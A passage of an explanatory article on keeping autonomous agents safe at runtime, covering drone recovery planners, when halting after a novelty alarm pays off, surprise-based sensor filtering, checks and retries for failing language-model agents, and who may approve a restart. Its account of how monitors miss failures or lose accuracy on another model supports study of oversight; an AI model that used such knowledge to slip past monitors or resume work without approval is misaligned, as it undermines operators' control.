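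The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the language model's response time, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. In timing tests with the drone's onboard computer, a query to GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average, and a faster model took 3.1 seconds. If answers are slower, the system has to keep its fallbacks available for longer, for example by hovering.

AESOP's designers chose its recovery regions. FORTRESS (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*) finds specific places that match general instructions such as "empty flat roofs". While the drone flies normally, one model marks possible landing spots in the camera image, and another lists hazards to avoid, such as people or high temperatures. After the alarm, a planner searches for a route that avoids obstacles and these hazards.

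The preparation took 13 to 27 seconds in total on the test drone, depending on the models. At 2.5 metres per second, a drone would cover 34 to 67 metres in that time. The work remaining after an alarm took about 1.3 seconds, or 3 metres of flight, and the time budget still has to include it.

FORTRESS also has to recognise unsafe places to land or walk. Ganai and colleagues tested its hazard check on a four-legged robot's observations in a room under construction, such as a ladder with or without a person on it. With the best of three text-processing models, the check identified 82% of unsafe scenes and 98% of safe ones. When asked directly, the language model o4-mini identified every unsafe scene but only 70% of the safe ones. FORTRESS had the better average, but missing 18% of unsafe scenes could be worse than rejecting some safe ones when choosing a landing place. The choice of text-processing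 model also mattered greatly. The one that did best on descriptions of boat trips identified only 59% of the unsafe scenes in the construction room.

Both systems depend on the machine responding to its controls as it did before. A drone with a damaged rotor might be unable to follow any of the prepared routes, so designers also need a fallback that works with reduced control.

### When halting is worth the cost

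An operator should halt the agent if the expected harm from continuing exceeds the cost of halting:

$$p \times C_{\text{harm}} > C_{\text{halt}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability, given the alarm, that continuing will cause harm, and $C_{\text{harm}}$ is the cost of that harm. The cost of halting includes lost work and the expected cost of any harm from the stop itself.

Even a good detector causes mostly needless halts if dangerous novelties are rare. Suppose a fleet of robots completes 100,000 episodes, of which 100 contain a dangerous novelty and another 500 contain a harmless one, like the recoloured cars in Freeway. The detector raises the alarm in 95% of the episodes in each group, because it measures unfamiliarity, not danger.

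| False alarm rate per nominal episode | Alarms for dangerous novelties | Alarms for harmless novelties | Alarms with no novelty | Share of alarms for dangerous novelties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 475 | 4,970 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 475 | 99 | 14% |

A stricter threshold nearly eliminates the alarms with no novelty, but the 475 alarms for harmless changes remain. Calibration on nominal episodes can't remove them, since the recordings don't contain those changes. (A real detector would probably also miss more dangerous novelties at the stricter threshold.)

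Halting after an alarm can be worthwhile even when most halts are needless. Suppose a dangerous novelty leads to an accident in 80% of cases if the policy continues, and an accident costs 100,000 dollars. At the 5% false alarm rate, the probability $p$ of an accident if the policy continues after an alarm is about 1.4%, so continuing has an expected cost of about 1,400 dollars. If a halt costs 200 dollars, stopping is better even though about 98% of halts are needless. But if stopping in traffic has a 2% chance of causing an equally costly accident, the expected cost of a halt is at least 2,000 dollars and continuing is better. A safer way to stop can therefore change the decision even if the detector stays the same.

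This rule is hard to apply because nobody knows $p$ for an unanticipated novelty, and a novelty score is not a probability of harm. Operators can instead calculate the break-even probability, which is 200/100,000, or 0.2%, in the example. They then only have to judge whether the risk after an alarm is likely to be higher than that.

Checking for danger after an alarm could reduce needless halts. In a test by Sinha and colleagues on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If those rates applied to the 5,540 alarms in the first row of the table, about 630 would lead to halts. That would save roughly 980,000 dollars, but the robots would keep operating through ten more dangerous novelties, at an expected cost of about 840,000 dollars.

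At the stricter threshold, the same check would save only about $105,000 in halt costs and still add $840,000 in expected accident costs. A fallible check is therefore worth adding only when there are very many needless alarms or halts are expensive.

### Filtering surprising inputs

If a sensor is at fault, the agent may be able to ignore it and keep working. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, by Zollicoffer and colleagues, presents a filter based on the world model's surprise, called WISER on the project page. For an agent with several sensors, the filter looks for the combination that causes the least surprise, and the policy uses only those sensors. During training, the system switches off sensors at random, so that a missing sensor doesn't cause surprise by itself.

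The number of sensor combinations doubles with each added sensor, so testing them all quickly becomes impractical. The method uses a much faster search, which performed about as well as an exhaustive one. In the driving simulator CARLA, Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted up to five sensors with faults such as glare and noise. As more sensors failed, the unmodified agent's score often fell to zero or below, while the filtered agent lost much less. Delayed readings were harder to handle, and every method performed worse with them.

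At least one sensor stayed clean in all of these tests, so they don't cover thick fog or dust that affects every sensor. For an agent with only one sensor, the filter rejects badly corrupted images and the policy acts on the world model's prediction instead. When a usable image arrives, the system realigns its internal state with it. This method also improved driving scores, but the predictions can drift from reality until a usable image arrives.

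The filter treats surprise as a sign of bad data. Suppose lava appears, and the camera shows it but a stored map does not. The camera causes the most surprise, so the filter may discard the only input that reveals the danger. The experiments don't show that the method can distinguish a faulty camera from one that correctly shows something new.

For a system that halts, filtering seems most useful while the system is stopping. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a policy could use the protected state estimate to take a cautious action such as pulling over. A car with a smeared lens might rely on its other sensors for the few seconds this takes. Finishing the journey that way would require much stronger evidence that the lens is the only problem.

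### Repairing language-model agents

Software agents can sometimes go back and try again, whereas a robot can't undo a collision. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) studied agents in which a language model carries out a task by writing text and calling tools, such as a search engine. The model's weights don't change while it works, as with the fixed policies discussed so far. But software can restore an earlier point in the conversation, and a second attempt from there can turn out differently because the model chooses its words partly at random. An added instruction can also change the model's behaviour without retraining.

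Dubey compared a monitor trained only on successful runs with exact checks, such as recalculating a total from the data the agent received. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 correct runs. The checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms. The checks use knowledge of the task, which gives them an advantage over a novelty score wherever designers can specify a correct result.

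In the repair experiment, the agents first completed 52% of 120 tasks correctly. Dubey took 55 failed runs, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and ran it again from there. Retrying without feedback repaired 16%. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right answer, repaired 45% and raised overall success to 73%. The checks hadn't flagged any correct runs, so the repairs broke none.

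These were fairly simple tasks, and Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the same group of runs. The detection result held up well on a later set of 120 runs, where the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures with no false alarms.

The repair result applies less well to novelty, because retrying helps only if the environment still works. In a smaller test, Dubey deliberately caused different kinds of failure. A retry repaired four of five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but broken tools returned the same faulty results again. Retrying would also fail in the gridworld if the key no longer opened the door. Stopping early still saved effort, as a rule against loops ended runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

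### Who may restart the agent

Simplex can return control automatically once the machine is in a safe state. This suits a passing disturbance, such as a gust of wind, but not a lasting novelty. If a backup moves the gridworld agent away from the lava and returns control to the policy, the agent will walk towards the lava again. After a novelty alarm, the fallback should therefore keep control until a person has looked for the cause. A low novelty score isn't enough reason to return control, because a world model's surprise can fall once the change has entered its history.

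Designers should decide how to respond to an alarm before they deploy the agent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an update strategy that specifies what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the problem. This strategy belongs with the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a defined environment. The safety case must be approved before deployment and maintained throughout operation.

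If the novelty lasts, the agent may be operating outside the environment that the safety case covers. It makes sense to treat a restart then as a new deployment and require approval from the people responsible for the safety case. An operator under pressure to resume work shouldn't make that decision alone. Operators could still be allowed to restart the agent after a clear false alarm if they record the evidence.

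The evidence needed to restart the agent should depend on what caused the alarm. For a false alarm, recordings and an inspection should show that nothing relevant has changed. After replacing a faulty motor, engineers should confirm that the machine again responds as it did in the nominal environment. If the change is permanent but seems harmless, the old policy needs supervised trials under the new conditions. If the policy has to be retrained, Hodge and colleagues' process calls for independent testers to verify the new model on data that wasn't used to train it.

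A few successful trials prove little. Testers need 299 independent episodes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% per episode. Simulated episodes count towards this total only if the simulator reproduces the novelty accurately, so engineers must first understand the change.

Engineers also have to recalibrate the detector after a permanent change, or it may halt the agent again for the same reason. In Dubey's experiments, a monitor calibrated on agents with one language model had an AUROC of 0.527 on agents with another, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new agents, its AUROC was 0.885.
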